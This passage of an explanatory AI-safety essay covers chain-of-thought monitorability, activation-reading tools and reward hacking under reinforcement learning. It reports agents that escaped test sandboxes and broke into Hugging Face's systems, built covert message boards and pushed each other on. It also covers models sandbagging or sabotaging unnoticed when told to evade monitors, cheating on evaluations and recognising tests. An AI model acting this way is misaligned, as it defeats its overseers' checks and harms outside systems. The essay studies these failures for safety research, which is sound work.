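Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could undermine this:

- With much more outcome-based RL, models may drift away from ordinary language, because nothing in the reward requires a person to understand the reasoning.
- Developers may train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or remove offensive content.
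- Training on the final answer may affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.
- New architectures may let models reason for longer internally, without writing anything down.

Korbak and colleagues, citing work by Baker and colleagues from March 2025, warn that training directly on an agent's chain of thought can make it less faithful. For example, developers might try to prevent cheating by penalising an agent whenever its chain of thought mentions a plan to cheat. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text, and a penalty based on the text doesn't distinguish between the two.

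Keeping the monitor out of the reward doesn't completely solve the problem. If developers use the monitor to find and close loopholes in their training environments, they will close the ones that models talk about openly. Over many training runs, this may favour models that exploit loopholes without mentioning them.

Researchers disagree about how strict to be. In the 2023 discussion, Christiano favoured rewarding good reasoning steps as a safer alternative to rewarding outcomes. Korbak and colleagues agree that such training might improve a model's alignment and think a small loss of monitorability could be worth it. They recommend that developers measure the loss and consider it when deciding whether to continue with a model.

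### Less monitorable in 2026

In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak gave another reason for optimism: models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. By September 2026 this had become less true. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

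When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, as the argument from need predicts. But in most of these tests the model was told to hide, so they measure its ability to hide rather than how often it would do so on its own.

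Astra also seems better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be real, but if the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain would also produce fewer flags.

It isn't clear that more RL caused the decline, because OpenAI compared two finished models that differ in many ways. One difference is that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more reasoning before writing a token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Pachocki co-wrote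 the 2025 paper with Korbak.

OpenAI says it still aims to keep models' reasoning monitorable, but concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, had already called chain-of-thought monitorability fragile in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* and recommended common standards for measuring it.

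### Reading a model's activations

The alternative is to look inside the model. Most current tools for this read activations, not weights, so they show what a model is doing with a particular input but don't list everything it has learned.

A recent example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find words that a model is ready to say but may never write. At each position in the text, a model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. The lens measures how a small change to h in layer ℓ at position t would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over many positions and 1,000 different prompts:

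J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

To read a particular activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into scores for words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into a score for each vocabulary word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those this activation tends to make the model say across many contexts. Averaging matters because the result from a single prompt would mix what the activation generally means with how the model uses it in that prompt.

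While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and a malicious instruction hidden in search results.

The lens can also reveal things that a test of behaviour would miss. In some safety evaluations, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before. They also examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in one that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score it, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

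These examples come closest to finding a trained habit without relying on what the model writes. But the researchers already knew what they had trained into both models, and a few suggestive words would be much harder to interpret in an ordinary agent with an unknown habit. If someone had used the lens on the goblin habit, it might have shown "goblin" shortly before the model wrote the word, but not the reward that had encouraged the habit.

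The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of a model's internal features lie outside the J-space, the set of representations that the lens picks out. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. A habit that runs automatically could therefore leave little trace in the J-space. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a simple example on an open model, so the method works outside Anthropic, at least on a small scale.

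Comparing a model before and after training can help show what the training changed. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the assistant developed from it. After training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared inside the model while it was still reading the user's message. They then tried to change this silent reasoning. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but didn't train its behaviour in uninterrupted tasks. Its behaviour in those tasks improved anyway, and words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement.

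## How does control differ when an agent learns in its weights?

Knowing what an agent has learned is useful mainly if someone can act on that knowledge. Control here means being able to predict what an agent will do with a new lesson, limit its effects, correct the lesson if it is wrong, and undo it.

As the goblin habit showed, a bad note is easier to remove than a bad habit in the weights. Notes and weights also differ in who can change them, when people can review a change and how far it spreads.

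| | Lesson in saved text or code | Lesson in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Anyone who controls the harness, and often the agent itself | Anyone who has the weights and can train them, usually the developer |
| When people can review it | Before each edit takes effect, if the harness waits for approval | During training and before release |
| How to test it | Run the agent with and without the edit | Compare the model before and after training on many tasks |
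| How to undo it | Delete or revert the edit | Restore earlier weights or train further |
| Where it spreads | To agents that load the same files | To every copy of the new model |

The table describes what is possible, but practice often falls short. Many self-improving agents save their notes with no human review. Deleting a note doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, and later notes may repeat the same mistake. The wide reach of a weight change can also be an advantage, because correcting the model once fixes the problem in every copy, while a corrected note has to be added to each agent's memory separately.

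The harness that Tang and colleagues built to test lessons before saving them also keeps checking them afterwards. It stores each lesson with its test results and a record of later violations, and stops using the lesson if the violations pass a threshold. Without this later monitoring, the AppWorld score fell from 78.8 to 77.2. It fell further, to 74.1, when a language model judged the lessons instead of automated checks, so how well text can be reviewed depends on the evidence the reviewer has.

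### How reinforcement learning can teach cheating

RL makes actions from high-reward rollouts more likely, however the agent earned the reward. If an agent finds the answer key and gets full marks, training will reinforce looking for answer keys. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure.

Impossible tasks are especially risky. Suppose a task can't be solved because a file is missing, but an agent can still get full marks by copying the answer from somewhere it shouldn't look. If one of four rollouts cheats and the other three fail, GRPO reinforces the cheating. On an ordinary task, some honest rollouts would also succeed and get a positive advantage. Here only cheating can earn one, so each group of rollouts either reinforces cheating or provides no learning signal.

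OpenAI found cases like this after a serious incident in July 2026. Agents in its internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their tasks. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

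OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how related behaviour had earned rewards in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could compare outputs with a hidden copy. It found a flaw in the setup, gained access to the original and copied it. This earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface could not set it. The agent gained administrator access to the test machine, used it to change the time and also earned a reward.

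OpenAI then reviewed past training rollouts with monitors that read the chain of thought. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. These figures include only what the monitors detected. OpenAI also notes that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

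### How much of the incident came from training?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training reinforced the cheating, which "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. OpenAI is somewhat more confident that training contributed to the agents' communication. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this generalised to improvised channels. Training then reinforced the use of those channels, which OpenAI thinks likely made the idea of using them more obvious to the agents during the evaluation.

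Other causes had little to do with what the model had learned:

- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 evaluation tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.
- OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.
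- Agents influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part.
- The evaluation ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

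An incident at OpenAI shows the difference between erasing text and changing weights. In May, agents built a message board inside a service that supplied software packages. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase the board. By July 8, agents had found another way to leave each other messages and built a new board. OpenAI points out that the agents' model had been trained while the first board existed. If training had taught the model to look for such channels, deleting the messages couldn't have removed the habit. But the agents still faced the same hard tasks with the same kind of shared service, so a model without that training might have done the same.

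After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, a production harness and system prompt made these attempts more than 100 times less frequent. So S can strongly limit a tendency in θ without removing it. This gives developers a quick way to control a trained model, but the protection is lost when someone runs the same weights without that harness.

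The outside investigation provides little evidence about the role of training. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the account of the training runs in May and June is OpenAI's own. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same model trained without rewards for cheating, which would be the clearest test of how much training contributed.

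### When cheating hides what an agent can do

Cheating also makes it hard to predict what an agent can do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face incident, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows how the model's estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

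| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at exploiting the test. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

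METR doesn't claim that RL caused the cheating. It mentions the model's tendencies, but also the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks. The result is consistent with RL causing the cheating, but doesn't test that explanation. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Agents with fixed weights drift too

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work, without anyone attacking them.

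In one experiment, a coding agent built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from fixing software bugs, so a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions might have approved them all.

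A change to the control code had a similar effect. An optimizer spent 20 rounds improving a harness for HumanEval programming problems. The resulting harness looked harmless. It had the model write three solutions, and a further step chose among them. But refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, so it could pick a working malicious program over a harmless simulation. An inspector could read exactly what this harness does, but would find the danger only by testing it on harmful requests.

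Shao and colleagues also found reward hacking in memory. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Across seven models, agents acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. The researchers designed the histories to contain misleading patterns, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

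They then let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

Training went wrong more gradually. Shao and colleagues followed Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights that wrote their own coding tasks and trained on them for 200 steps. The models' safety scores fell over the run, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Regular tests catch a slow decline more easily than a sudden one, since the customer-service agent would have passed its test at round 50. But the memory result comes from one scenario with ten requests per test, so it isn't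 clear that memory generally fails more suddenly than training.

Simple corrections made both kinds of agent safer but didn't fully restore safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. Unlike the trained model, the fixed-weight agent can be reset by emptying its memory. This returns it exactly to the version that refused 99.4% of requests, but also deletes any useful strategies it had saved.

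### Wrong memories with high scores

An agent that grades its own work can also come to trust its mistakes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and judge their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

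If these grades go into memory, a wrong answer can become an example for later tasks. The agent then makes more mistakes and saves some of those as successes too. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

e = e₀ + κp,

where e₀ is its error rate when all the memories it trusts are correct, and κ measures how much wrong memories mislead it. If the agent accepts a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its correct ones, the proportion of newly trusted memories that are wrong is

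eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated these values for an agent that answers questions by writing database queries: e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. If memory had no effect on later errors, 28% of trusted memories would be wrong. But a memory bank in which 28% are wrong raises the error rate to about 43%, which makes 39% of the next trusted memories wrong. As this repeats, the share of wrong memories settles at 45%. The observed share was 42%, which is close to the prediction. However, the researchers estimated the values from the same agent's records, so this is a weaker test than predicting the share for a new agent.

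Even self-graded memory helped a little, raising the agent's accuracy on 1,534 database questions from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%. Asadolahi and colleagues then lowered the scores of memories that showed signs of error, such as a query that failed or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. This raised accuracy to 56.9%, averaged over two runs, without using correct answers or changing the model. About 90% of the flagged memories were wrong.

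Asking a stronger model to regrade the memories worked much less well than checking them against retrieved documents. In the bank of factual answers, the correlation between stored scores and correctness was 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, while the document check raised it to 0.81. Three GPT-5.4 models voting together did no better than one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. To correct an agent's memory, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't share the agent's errors, and greater capability alone doesn't provide it.

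Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe other ways in which memory can go wrong. Repeated summaries can gradually distort a fact, an agent can reinforce a poor procedure, and false or malicious text from outside can enter the memory as knowledge. They propose that a separate part of the system should check each update for consistency and control who can access it, so that the agent isn't free to rewrite its own memory. They also propose letting old memories fade according to

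w = exp(−(t/η)^k),

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the memory, η sets how quickly memories fade and k sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and k = 1, a memory's weight falls to 37% after a month without use, and the harness archives or deletes it once the weight is low enough. This would clear out stale facts, but an overrated memory that the agent keeps using would stay fresh. The proposal is conceptual, so it offers no measurements of how well these safeguards work together.

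### Changes after the evaluation

Before release, a developer tests a model with particular weights θ in a particular harness S, but users can change S the next day. Davidson and colleagues described this problem early, in a December 2023 review of ways to improve a model without expensive retraining. They pointed out that many people could make such improvements.

Recuris and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra showed how large the gains can be. The coding agent's drop in refusals shows that safety can change as well. An evaluation in a simple harness may therefore miss what an agent will later be able and willing to do.

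Testing with the best available harness would narrow the gap, but nobody can test harnesses that don't exist yet. Someone would have to repeat the important tests whenever S changes substantially, and an agent that edits its own notes after every task changes S constantly. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still monitor how people use it and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, anyone can build a new harness around them without the developer knowing.

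When an agent learns in its weights, the developer has more control over how it changes. Users of a closed model usually can't retrain it, so the developer can test each new version before releasing it. This gives regulators and outside evaluators a small number of organisations to watch and a clear moment to intervene. One company's mistakes also matter more, because a bad lesson that the tests miss reaches every user of that version.

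### When the training run is where things go wrong

Testing a model before release can't prevent an incident that happens during training. The events that preceded the Hugging Face break-in began on May 8, when an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get internet access through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note asking for a missing file. By May 26, agents had used information from such notes to reach the internet.

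Being able to stop a run helps only if the people watching it know what would justify stopping it. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation that was using the improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

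After the incident, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and paused RL on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026. A few decisions inside a company can stop a large training run. Harness learning lacks this form of control because nobody can stop every user from editing a skill file.

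OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Checking during learning brings training closer to how a careful harness handles edits. But a training run produces far too many rollouts for people to read, so these checks depend on other models.

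More of OpenAI's graders now also assess how an agent completed a task, not only whether it did, and they reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier example of an impossible task, an honest rollout could then earn a reward too. But long tasks require persistence, and rewarding agents for stopping gives them an incentive to call a hard task impossible.

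It will be hard to verify that training has made an agent behave well. In its June evaluation, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught them to avoid detection instead of to behave well. It argues that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.
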